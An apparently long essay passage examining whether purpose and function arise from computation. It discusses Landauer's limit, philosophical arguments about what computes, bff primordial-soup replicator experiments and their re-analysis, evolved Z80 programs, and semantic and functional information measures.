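The limit applies to erasing, not to computing in general. Copying a bit into a blank cell turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. There are still two possible states, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to this step. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping a record of its steps and later running them backwards. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges in a note that reversible computing is possible in theory. In practice, a machine with limited memory that keeps receiving new information must eventually erase some information.

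In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017), Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues used a generalised form of Landauer's limit to judge how efficiently cells work. They treated making a protein as arranging a random supply of 20 kinds of amino acid into one particular order. The minimum energy for each amino acid is then kT ln 20. DNA has four letters, so its minimum is kT ln 4 per letter.

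| Operation | Minimum (joules) | Actual cost (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 26 |
| Copying a letter of DNA | 5.74 × 10⁻²¹ | 9.50 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 165 |
| One bit operation in a supercomputer of the time | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ | about 180 million |

Cells may be closer to the limit than this suggests, because the minimums leave out the energy needed to gather molecules from the surrounding liquid. When Kempes and colleagues treated every amino acid as distinguishable from every other, which accounts for some of that energy, the minimum for a protein rose by a factor of about 1.6.

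So information and the second law are linked, because a cell can't put amino acids into a particular order without using some free energy. But the minimum is only about 4% of what a ribosome uses, so it can hardly be the main reason that living things need power. Cells also have to form chemical bonds, work quickly and avoid mistakes. Nor does the limit give matter any tendency to start computing. It sets the minimum dissipation for erasing information, much as England's bound does for making a replicator, and neither minimum is a reason to expect more erasure or replication.

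### Can a rock compute?

Kempes and colleagues count a biological process as computation if it is reliable and repeatable, and especially if it can clearly be modelled as a digital operation. DNA copying meets this standard, so template copying might count as computation. Someone could use this to defend the claim that all self-copying requires computation. But a looser standard makes that claim less informative, and some philosophers have argued that everything computes if the standard is loose enough.

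Hilary Putnam gave an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A simple program might switch back and forth between two states, P and Q. A rock's atoms are always moving, so over four minutes it passes through four slightly different physical states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, one each minute. If P means "s₁ or s₃" and Q means "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, just as the program requires. A longer program needs only a longer list of states. John Searle argued similarly in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure. He concluded that people assign computation to things and that it isn't part of physics.

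If Putnam and Searle are right that rocks compute as much as cells do, it means little to say that purpose arises wherever computation is possible.

The usual reply is that a computer must also be a system that *would* have behaved differently given a different input. Putnam's labels for the rock's states describe only what happened in those four minutes. A ribosome meets the condition, because if a mutation changes CGA to UGA, it stops where it would have added arginine, whether or not anyone describes it as computing. David Chalmers pointed out in 1996 that this condition alone is too weak for simple programs with no input, because almost anything with a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required the program's separate parts to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, which rocks and walls are very unlikely to satisfy for any complicated program.

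Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that accounts like this still count too many things as computers. A stomach also gives different outputs for different inputs, and so does a planet, if its starting position is the input and its later position is the output. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to compute, which means handling its inputs by a rule that doesn't depend on what they are made of. A stomach's function is to digest, which depends on the food's chemistry. His definition also explains the dropped calculator's answer of 5 for 2 + 2 as a failure to perform its function.

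Combined with this definition, Agüera y Arcas's argument is circular. He explains function by computation, which Piccinini explains partly by function. If both explanations are right, neither accounts for where function came from.

Piccinini can avoid circularity because he and Corey Maley explained functions in 2017 without mentioning computation. They described functions as stable contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. But this makes function more basic than computation. Computation could then help explain how organisms came to have such elaborate functions, but it couldn't explain why anything has a function at all.

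Another option is to define computation without mentioning function, as Joe Dewhurst proposed in 2018. On this definition, a computer is any mechanism with the right kind of physical structure, whether or not it is for anything. This suits Agüera y Arcas's account of origins better, because he can begin with purposeless mechanisms that follow rules, add that some of them copy themselves, and say that function appears only once copying does. But such mechanisms can't make mistakes, so nothing would be wrong with the calculator. Since Agüera y Arcas also wants to call some computers broken, he seems to need Dewhurst's definition for the origin of purpose and a richer one, closer to Piccinini's, for the breakage test.

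He could also rely less on computation and more on construction. Pesavento observed that the output of von Neumann's machine is a construction, an object of the same kind as the machine that made it. Everything in a cellular automaton consists of cell states, so printing out a machine is the same as building it. In chemistry, the two are different. A laptop can list the amino acids in every protein of a bacterium without making a single protein. To copy itself, a bacterium has to make the proteins, which takes materials and free energy. A biologist can explain how it does this, and how its parts contribute, without deciding whether the process counts as computation.

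## Did purpose appear by itself in a soup of random programs?

In bff, as in a cellular automaton, writing out a program is the same as building it, which makes it a convenient place to look for replicators that nobody designed. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reported that such replicators often appeared and took over.

The team adapted bff from Brainfuck, an eight-instruction language that Urban Müller, a physics student, invented in the 1990s. Brainfuck keeps its program and data apart, but bff puts both on one tape so that programs can change themselves. Bff also replaces Brainfuck's instructions for reading from a keyboard and writing to a screen with instructions for copying bytes from one place on the tape to another.

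The main experiment goes as follows:

1. Fill 131,072 tapes with random bytes, 64 to a tape. A byte is a number from 0 to 255.
2. Pair the tapes at random and join each pair end to end, making tapes of 128 bytes.
3. Run each joined tape as a single program, starting from its first byte. Stop after 8,192 characters, or sooner if the program needs a matching bracket and there isn't one.
4. Cut the tape in the middle and return both halves to the soup, with whatever changes the program made.
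5. Give each byte a 0.024% chance of changing at random, and go back to step 2.

Each round is called an epoch. The number of tapes in the soup stays constant, and the procedure does not score the programs or reward copying.

Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. Two markers, head 0 and head 1, move along the tape.

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one byte left or right |
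| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract 1 from the byte at head 0, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | Copy the byte at head 0 to head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte at head 1 to head 0 |
| `[` | If the byte at head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

A random tape has only two or three instructions on average, so at first most encounters change nothing.

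### How a program copies itself

One replicator from the soup, slightly tidied up, begins with the eight characters `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same eight in reverse, `]-]>.{[[`. The 48 bytes in between are filler. Suppose it comes first in a pair, so it fills positions 0 to 63 and its partner fills 64 to 127. Both heads start at 0.

The two opening brackets do nothing, because byte 0 isn't zero. Then `{` moves head 1 one step left, which wraps it around to position 127, the end of the tape. The `.` copies byte 0 there, `>` moves head 0 to position 1, and `]` sends the computer back to the second `[`. On the next pass, byte 1 is copied to position 126. After 64 passes, the partner's tape holds the whole replicator written backwards. The working parts read the same in both directions, so the copy works too. The loop continues until it reaches the limit, writing the copy back over the original,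 which changes nothing.

Changing one byte can have quite different effects, depending on which byte it is:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A filler byte becomes a different filler byte | The program still copies itself, and the copies inherit the change |
| The `.` near the start becomes filler | The heads keep moving, but the program copies nothing |
| The `.` near the end becomes filler | The program still copies itself, but none of its copies can |
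| A filler byte becomes zero | The inner loop stops there, `-` turns the zero into 255, and the outer loop restarts the copying |

A careless breakage test would miss the function in the third case. The parent never runs its last eight characters, so damaging them does it no harm, and their function shows only in the next generation. The fourth case shows what the outer loop does. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared in epoch 2,355 and could not handle zeros. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over.

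### How often replicators took over

To notice a takeover without reading 131,072 tapes, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured what they called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n.

H is the average information per byte, calculated only from how often each value occurs. K is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes in it. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team estimated it by compressing the soup and measuring its size. In a random soup, H is 8 bits and compression doesn't shrink the soup, so H − K/n is about 0. If every tape were a copy of one tape with 64 different bytes, H would be 6 bits and K/n almost 0, so H − K/n would be about 6. A soup of all zeros also scores 0, because H and K/n are both about 0.

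They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

| Version | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one working replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The second row shows that the soup doesn't need random mutation. The third suggests that replicators were rarely there from the start. The team concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. But the fourth row shows that a working replicator usually fails to take over within 128 epochs. For example, if it comes second in its pair, the other program's code may destroy it. Compression can't detect a replicator that appears and then dies out.

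Other languages gave similar results. In a version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, almost every soup made the transition within 1,000 epochs. One of that version's instructions copies a byte to the same place on the other tape, so a single byte can copy itself. Replicators also appeared with the instruction sets of two real processors from the 1970s, the Intel 8080 and the Zilog Z80. On the 8080, they consisted of two bytes, repeated.

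The exception was SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, and it allows replicators, but the shortest one the team managed to write was 60 bytes, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. A replicator often took over quickly when they put one into the soup, but without one the soup stayed almost completely random after billions of runs.

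The chance of drawing a particular 25 bytes is about one in 10^60, although other SUBLEQ replicators may be easier to find by chance. This counts against the claim that purpose arises wherever computation is possible. Agüera y Arcas includes "enough time" among his conditions, but if that means longer than the age of the universe, the claim is of little use for predicting what will happen. The length of the simplest replicator seems to matter more than whether the language can compute everything.

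### Finding a replicator without interaction

In July 2026 the same Google group published a re-analysis, with Agüera y Arcas among its five authors. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new test that detects replicators directly, without waiting for them to take over.

The detector places a program before a string of random bytes and runs the pair. It then takes the second half of the result, pairs it with new random bytes in the same way, and continues for five generations. It does this along nine separate lines of descent and counts how many of the 64 positions keep the same byte in at least three of them. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. Following several generations rules out programs whose copies cannot copy themselves. The detector ignores programs that copy themselves to a different position on the tape, so it may miss some of the soup's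 cruder replicators.

Knierim and colleagues compared ordinary interaction with drawing new random programs. They mainly used a variant of bff with only one copy instruction, which also moves the reading head, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
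| Random draws, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random draws, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random draws, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps a program start with its heads exactly one tape's length apart, so that it copies each byte to the same place on the partner. With that adjustment, random drawing needs about a fiftieth as many tests as interaction does. (The paper says a twenty-fifth, which seems to compare programs with interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

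Drawing whole new programs may add far more randomness than the soup ever gets, so the researchers also tried mutating existing programs. They changed each byte with a probability between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, close to the rate at which bytes change in the soup. When all new values were equally likely, this took between 200 million and 950 million tests. With the best mixture of bytes, it took between 520,000 and 1.9 million, again fewer than interaction took.

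They concluded that interaction in bff "is not an unusually powerful search operator". That seems right, but interaction still beats unbiased mutation by a factor of at least 40. The mixtures that beat interaction came from people who knew what a copying loop needs, whereas the soup had to become rich in instructions on its own. It evidently did, since drawing bytes at the frequencies it produced was 17 times as efficient as drawing them evenly. This supports the book's remark that code tends to produce more code, but not the stronger claim that this process is far more creative than random mutation.

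### Does function come from mergers?

The stronger claim matters because Agüera y Arcas bases an account of function on it. Symbiogenesis is the merging of separate living things into a new kind of thing. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed the best-known case, in which one cell engulfed a bacterium about two billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy. The merger gave the bacterium's energy-making machinery a new function, because it now served the host as well as the bacterium.

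In the Antikythera text, Agüera y Arcas says the same thing happens in bff. Short pieces of code that copy themselves imperfectly combine into better replicators, so that "each larger replicator is composed of smaller ones". From bff, he predicts that symbiogenesis drives innovation more than random mutation does. He made the same case in a 2025 lecture, presented in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Evolution “Doesn’t Need” Mutation* (2026), whose title goes further than his prediction.

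Knierim and colleagues tested whether replicators need such mergers. They defined a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that had never been copied together, and recorded the family tree of every merger in the soup. They set limits on how many layers of earlier mergers a new one could build on, or how many different ancestors it could have. Whenever an interaction exceeded a limit, they cancelled it and returned both programs unchanged.

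Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest ordinary limits. In the extreme case, the researchers cancelled every interaction that copied anything, so programs could change one another only by adding or subtracting 1. Even then, a replicator had appeared in 40% of runs after 50 million epochs. But blocking mergers stopped replicators from taking over the soup.

| Claim | After the re-analysis |
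|---|---|
| Replicators can arise from random bytes without a designed ancestor | Stands |
| The soup can reach a takeover without random mutation | Stands |
| A first replicator has to be built from smaller ones | Fails, since random drawing produces whole replicators |
| Bff shows that mergers produce more novelty than mutation | Loses its main support |
| Replicators keep merging after a takeover | Not tested |
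| Mergers matter in the history of life | Rests on biology, not on bff |

The last row has good evidence of its own. Nearly half of the human genome consists of pieces of DNA that could once copy or move themselves, and some genes from ancient viruses now help form the placenta. Knierim and colleagues still believe that organisms make powerful use of exchanging and recombining genes, but they no longer regard interaction in bff as a good model of this.

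Agüera y Arcas also writes that symbiosis is "the very essence of functionality", and his example is again the kidney's dependence on the liver and heart. That dependence didn't require a merger either, because the organs all grow from one fertilised egg and were never separate organisms. Mutual dependence may be essential to function, but merging is only one way for such dependence to arise.

### Why spreading matters more

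The difference between finding a replicator and having it spread matters more to the argument about purpose than the dispute over mergers does. Random drawing finds replicators quickly, but each one is an isolated accident that leaves no descendants. In the soup, a successful replicator can keep doubling, and 17 doublings are enough to take it from one tape to all 131,072. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that takeover is much slower on a grid where programs meet only their neighbours, because the replicators have to spread outward as a wave.

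Once replicators spread, their abilities begin to explain what the soup contains, as toughness did for Otto's six-ring fibres. If zeros are common, later tapes will tend to have the outer loop that deals with zeros, partly because it deals with them. A replicator drawn at random may have the same loop, but only by luck.

The re-analysis does little to weaken the view that purpose depends on dynamic stability, which needs replicators that persist, however they began. If anything, it makes the first replicator seem easier to produce, at least in languages where short programs can copy themselves. But it does mean that any purpose begins after the first replicator.

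### Programs that copy and calculate

A replicator that only copies itself is a rather limited example of purpose. In *Co-Evolution of Self-Replication and Function in a Digital Primordial Soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added selection pressure for programs to do something besides copy themselves. They spread 524,288 random 32-byte programs across 32 grids and ran them on a simulated Z80. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as n + 1 or n³ + n² + n.

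Before an interaction, the system put a number n into one of the processor's registers, which are small stores for values, and checked another for the right answer. A program that was right for three random values of n always went on to interact, while one that failed had a 30% chance of doing so. The system never copied a program as a reward, so a program that could calculate but not copy itself left no offspring.

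Two kinds of replicator usually appeared in turn. The first repeated a pair of instructions, Load and Push, each pair writing two bytes onto the neighbour's tape. The repeated pairs filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these replicators spread. The second kind was built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These replicators needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved polynomials rose again. The change from the first kind to the second also happened without any polynomials to solve, but more slowly.

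When the researchers disabled LDIR and its close relatives, a third kind evolved that used a loop to repeat LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. This kind consistently replaced the Load–Push kind only when programs had polynomials to solve. Without polynomials, the replacement was still incomplete after a million epochs.

Cicala and colleagues also tested how well each kind withstands damage. In each trial, they changed one random byte and ran the program, repeating this until they had made one, four or eight mutations. They ran 100 trials for each number of mutations. In every case, LDIR replicators were most likely to still copy themselves perfectly, followed by LDD and then Load–Push replicators. Much of this difference follows from how many bytes each kind needs. If a replicator needs b of its 32 bytes, m random mutations all miss those bytes with probability (1 − b/32)^m.

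| Replicator | Bytes it needs | All miss: 1 mutation | 4 mutations | 8 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIR | 4 | 88% | 59% | 34% |
| LDD | 11 | 66% | 19% | 3% |
| Load–Push | 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are calculated minimums for survival. Actual survival can be higher, because some changes to a working byte do no harm.

The breakage test is also useful on these programs because it can show that different bytes do different jobs. One program that evolved to calculate n + 1 copies itself and does the calculation with nine bytes, written in hexadecimal as E0 5E 0E 09 ED B0 14 5A 76. ED B0 is the copying instruction LDIR, 14 adds one to the input, 5A moves the result to where the system looks for it, and 76 stops the program. If ED were replaced with 00, the program would still give the right answer but couldn't copy itself, whereas replacing 14 with 00 would leave it able to copy itself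 but make it answer n.

It's less clear whose purpose the arithmetic serves. The researchers chose the polynomials, much as a breeder chooses which dogs to mate, but they didn't choose everything that followed. In some runs, they penalized long calculations during the test but not during interaction. A minority of programs then evolved to stop early only when the input register held a nonzero value, which happened in most tests but never at the start of an interaction. These programs had begun to use the register to distinguish tests from interactions.

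The system solved fewer polynomials when programs had to find their own way to copy. In a control experiment where the system did all the copying, it solved over 96% of the quadratics on average, compared with roughly 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. For cubics, the success rates were 21–31% with built-in copying and 4–7% when programs copied themselves. Building the copying in would be better if the aim were simply to get good calculators.

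### Did the designers put the copying in?

An obvious objection is that the bff team had already built in much of the purpose. Before finding programs that copied, the team had replaced Brainfuck's input and output with instructions for copying bytes, and had joined tapes in pairs so that there was always somewhere to copy to. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that in program-based systems generally, most of the constructor, in von Neumann's sense, is in the interpreter or virtual machine that runs the programs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that bff has a fixed interpreter. The code runs on this interpreter but never copies it.

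In the 2024 interview *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, the physicist Sean Carroll said that replication is "not put in by hand", unlike in many simulations of evolution. Agüera y Arcas said the aim was to have "as few givens as possible".

Both sides have a point, because copying a byte is different from a program copying itself. The instruction `.` copies the byte under one head to the position of the other. A program has to combine it with movement and a loop to copy 64 bytes in order, and nobody wrote that combination into the programs. The Z80 is a better reply to the objection, since its engineers chose the instructions decades earlier for ordinary computing.

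Still, the copy instruction makes a replicator much shorter. Ordinary Brainfuck can copy a number with one head and only addition and subtraction, using the nine characters `[->+>+<<]`. These reduce the current byte to zero while adding its value to the next two, which must both start at zero. That copies one byte a short distance, and copying a whole tape this way would take many more characters. SUBLEQ has no copy instruction, and no replicators appeared in it. We can't tell from this whether the cause was the missing instruction or the length of the replicator, since the replicator is long in large part because the instruction is missing.

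How much the designers supplied therefore varies from one system to another. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a toy language whose rules allow exactly one sequence, SFTM, to copy itself, so the designers chose the replicator in advance. In Forth, where a single byte can be a replicator, they supplied almost as much. Programs in bff have to assemble a loop, and the Z80's LDD replicators have to set up their registers and build a loop around an instruction that copies a single byte. Langton's standard is that the parent should be mainly responsible for the copy, and the LDD replicators meet it much better than the Forth byte does.

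Chemistry helps too, because the letters in a strand of RNA naturally attract their partners. But nobody chose that attraction in the hope of seeing replicators, and chemists have yet to show that it makes it easy for the first replicators to arise. The experiments support the claim that if the rules make it easy to copy a small piece, then copying a whole program can arise by chance and spread. They don't show how often a universe would have such rules.

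### Purposive, or only self-copying?

Agüera y Arcas calls the code after a takeover "obviously purposive, in the sense that its function can be analyzed and reverse-engineered". The description is fair in that sense, because someone can explain how the eight characters of the palindromic replicator work together and predict which changes will stop it. By Cummins's standard the instructions have causal-role functions, because arranged this way they can copy a tape, which none of them can do alone.

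But this sense of "purposive" is weak, since an engineer could also analyse how jammed boulders span a ravine. We need a further reason to say that the replicator's loop is *for* copying and doesn't merely copy. The most likely reason is that the loop exists because earlier loops copied. Replicators after a takeover therefore have a much better claim to purpose than boulders do.

It also means that bytes that look useless can have a function. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put all their Forth code on one long tape, the replicators that evolved tended to begin with a long stretch that did nothing, followed by a short copying loop. The computer started at random places on the tape, and starting in the middle of a loop usually caused an error. The idle stretch probably made a safe start more likely. Changing one of its bytes to another harmless byte would break nothing, but the stretch as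 a whole may have been there because it protected the loop.

Breakage can also mislead in the other direction. A random generator could produce a bff tape identical to one whose ancestors have been copying themselves for a thousand epochs. The same changes would break both tapes, so if only the tape with copying ancestors has a purpose, breaking them could not reveal the difference.

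## Can function be measured as a physical quantity?

Any measure that depends only on a thing's present structure and surroundings would give those two tapes the same score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a measure of this kind that would apply to any physical system, including rocks, hurricanes and artificial cells, which have no history of natural selection.

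Their proposal works like a mathematical breakage test. An investigator destroys the match between a system and its surroundings without damaging either, lets both evolve under the laws of physics, and measures whether the system becomes worse at keeping itself in existence, and by how much. If it does, at least part of the match was helping it persist.

### Scrambling one bit

Quanta Magazine explained the idea with a bacterium that swims left or right toward food, and the arithmetic for such a case is short. Let Y be the side the food is on, with both sides equally likely. Let X be an internal state of the bacterium that points left or right, and suppose it always points toward the food. The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits that someone learns about one by finding out the other:

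I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Only two combinations occur, left with left and right with right, and each has probability ½. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, so the total is 1 bit.

Replacing p(x,y) with p(x)p(y) scrambles the match. This amounts to taking many bacteria, each in its own dish, and swapping them between dishes at random. Half the internal states still point left and half the dishes still have food on the left, but all four combinations now have probability 1/4, so the mutual information is 0.

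Suppose the bacterium has time to try only one side and starves if it picks the wrong one. What scrambling does to its chances depends on how it behaves:

| What the bacterium does | Survival before scrambling | Survival after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Swims the way its internal state points | 100% | 50% |
| Always swims left | 50% | 50% |
| Swims the opposite way | 0% | 50% |

All three bacteria start with the same bit of information. The second doesn't use it, and the third would be better off without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would say that the third bacterium's information has negative value.

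They call the measure of how well a system keeps itself in existence its viability, V. The chance of survival is one option, but then someone has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a living bacterium. They mainly used negative entropy instead:

V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each state the system could be in at the end of a chosen period. A living thing occupies a tiny share of the states its atoms could be in, so if its entropy is high, it is probably dead.

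For the first bacterium, suppose that a dead cell has 2⁴⁰ times as many possible states as a living one. Scrambling then lowers V by 21 bits. One bit comes from the new uncertainty about whether the cell is alive, and the other 20 come from the even chance of 40 extra bits of entropy. The numbers for real cells are far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* makes a living cell. If death led to complete disorder, scrambling the one bit would lower V by about 23 million bits.

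Using entropy lets us compare the energy needed to acquire information with the energy gained from it. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places. Finding out which one takes at least kT ln 2 of work, the same tiny amount as Landauer's limit for erasing a bit, and knowing the answer gains half a million joules on average. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that a thing is still what it was. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, as they point out, and so does a frozen carcass.

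### Bits that make no difference

Systems also match their surroundings in ways that don't matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 bit about where its food is and 1,000 bits about other things. To separate the two, they scramble only part of the match at a time. A function φ sorts the possible surroundings into groups, and the investigator swaps systems only between surroundings in the same group. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability unchanged:

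semantic information = min I(X; φ(Y)), over every φ that leaves V as it was.

For the system with 1,001 bits, the answer is 1. They also worked through a less obvious case, in which food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and can eat anything at most one place away. It begins with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information, which specify the food's exact location. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it only needs to distinguish the far left, the middle three and the far right. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

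This method handles backups better than breaking one part at a time. If an agent has the locations of two equally good meals and can reach only one in time, it can lose either location without harm, but not both. The minimum it needs is then the information about one meal. As with a pair of kidneys, though, neither can be singled out as the one that matters.

### Foragers with faulty sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that moves across a flat square at constant speed, burning fuel. When food comes within a distance R, a sensor turns the forager toward it, and the forager eats whatever comes within a shorter distance r. The researchers did the scrambling by making the sensor inaccurate. At noise level η, the forager's heading could be wrong by up to 180° ×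 η in either direction, so each detection supplied log₂(1/η) bits. They measured viability as expected lifetime and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Small errors hardly mattered, because the forager still passed close enough to the food to eat it. It missed some food only when the error could exceed the angle whose sine is r/R. R was four times r, so this angle was 14.5°, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection. With less information, lifetimes fell steeply. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burned fuel, and it was the same for four ways of searching.

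The figure of 3.6 bits, however, depends on a judgement that a loss of viability of a few per cent is too small to matter. Any error makes the forager travel slightly farther, so viability drops a little even above the threshold. By the paper's formula, food at the edge of the sensor's range is in effect about 4% farther away at the threshold than it would be with a perfect sensor. A perfect sensor supplies an unlimited number of bits, and if viability must not fall at all, every one of them counts as semantic.

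The information is also less useful when food is plentiful. With the main simulation's settings, a forager that always sets off in a random direction should live for about 0.83 of the time a full tank of fuel lasts. It starts with half a tank, so it would live for 0.5 of that time if it found no food. If food were two and a half times as common, even this forager would almost never starve, so it would have little use for a sensor, much as yeast in a rich broth has little use for many of its genes.

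*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) has since extended the approach to a model of a whole planet. *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes an experiment in a flow reactor and suggests also looking for semantic information in synthetic cells, which would take the theory beyond simulations.

### The same information, opposite results

The amount of information passing between a controller's parts doesn't by itself show whether the controller does its job. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) considered a controller that receives a random 0 or 1 and has to respond with the same digit. A sensor passes the digit to a memory, the memory determines an action, and the action produces the response. These three steps go wrong 10%, 5% and 10% of the time. In one version the action follows the memory, and in the other it does the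 opposite. Over 100,000 trials, the first version succeeded 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%, although the links carried the same amounts of information in both (0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits).

LuValle and colleagues also proved that information is necessary for this task. A controller that fails in a fraction ε of trials, where ε is less than 1/2, needs at least

1 − h(ε) bits at each link, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

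A success rate of 78.8% corresponds to about 0.25 bits. But an investigator can tell the good controller from the bad one only by specifying separately what the response should be.

If the controllers' survival depended on responding correctly, Kolchinsky and Wolpert could tell them apart, because the bad controller's information would have negative value. The *amount* of semantic information would not distinguish them, since it includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. A system can therefore have a lot of semantic information and be very bad at surviving.

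A larger gap is that many functions don't depend on a match with anything that varies. A skull protects the brain in the same way whatever is happening outside, so there is no match to scramble, and the skull adds nothing to an animal's semantic information. A kidney produces more urine when a person drinks more, and that adjustment could count, but its steady filtering would not, even though a person can't live without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could also measure information shared between parts of a system. This would include more of the kidney's adjustments but still leave out the skull.

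### Counting how many things could do the job

Functional information doesn't have this problem, because it starts from a task and not from a correlation. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed it in 2003, and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues developed it in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). The definition is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the task at least to degree E.

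Suppose that one random sequence in 10¹¹ makes a molecule that binds a target at least as tightly as required. Anthony Keefe and Szostak estimated roughly this frequency in 2001 for random proteins that bind ATP. The functional information is then

I = log₂ 10¹¹ = 11 × 3.32 = 36.5 bits.

If the experimenter demands tighter binding, which only one sequence in 10¹⁴ achieves, the figure rises to 46.5 bits. Each extra bit means half as many sequences bind tightly enough. An RNA molecule of n letters has 4ⁿ possible sequences, so its functional information can't exceed 2n bits, and one with 36.5 bits must be at least 19 letters long.

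The same formula works for quite different things. Hazen and colleagues imagined ten-letter messages, such as FIREONMAIN, that would bring the fire brigade to a burning house at Main and Maple Streets. If about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, each scores about 37 bits (the chapter gives 36), almost the same as the 36.5 bits for binding ATP. The score measures how rare an ability is among the alternatives, which has little to do with how much anything depends on it, so a protein that binds ATP would score the same in a sealed bottle where nothing needs ATP.

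Szostak estimated functional information in the laboratory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*, he made many RNA molecules, isolated those that bound a chosen target, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders rose toward the theoretical maximum.

For anything much more complicated than a short molecule, researchers can examine only a small sample of the possibilities. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) reports that a simulated cell needed 1.34 bits to be viable, which means that about 40% of the strands considered for one of its components would make the cell viable. The researchers simulated only 160 strands because the full set was far too large to search, so a different sample could have given a different number for the same cell.

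The search for replicators in bff shows how much the set of alternatives matters. Judging by how many random programs Knierim and colleagues had to draw to find one, a replicator has about 25 bits when all byte values are equally likely and about 16.5 bits with their most favourable mixture of bytes, even though the task is the same.

### A proposed law of nature

Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues proposed in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) that functional information tends to increase in any system that can take many different configurations, provided that something selects among them for a function. They intended this law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. For example, about 20 kinds of mineral condensed from the cooling gas around old stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds.

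To include minerals, they treated persistence itself as something configurations can be selected for. A mineral can persist by resisting change, and a living thing through processes that sustain it. They also argued that there is selection for novelty, which favours systems that can keep producing new functions. Some biologists have taken up the idea, and *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* lists the law among its principles.

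It's unclear how much the law adds to the definition of functional information. If selection keeps only the configurations that do a task better, a smaller fraction of all configurations can match them, so their functional information for that task goes up automatically. For other tasks it may go down. Spiegelman's RNA became better at being copied but lost its ability to infect bacteria, so whether its functional information rose depends on which function we measure. Wong and colleagues accept that a system may lose some functions while improving at the one under selection. But if people can decide afterwards which function was under selection, they can make almost any outcome fit the law.

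Wong and colleagues did name a function in advance for one case, Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks down methane in Titan's atmosphere, producing hydrogen and, after further reactions, acetylene. They suggested that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, a sheet of carbon that takes up hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could then help make new methane, which would keep the cycle going. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will fly on Titan, could look for signs of this chemistry.

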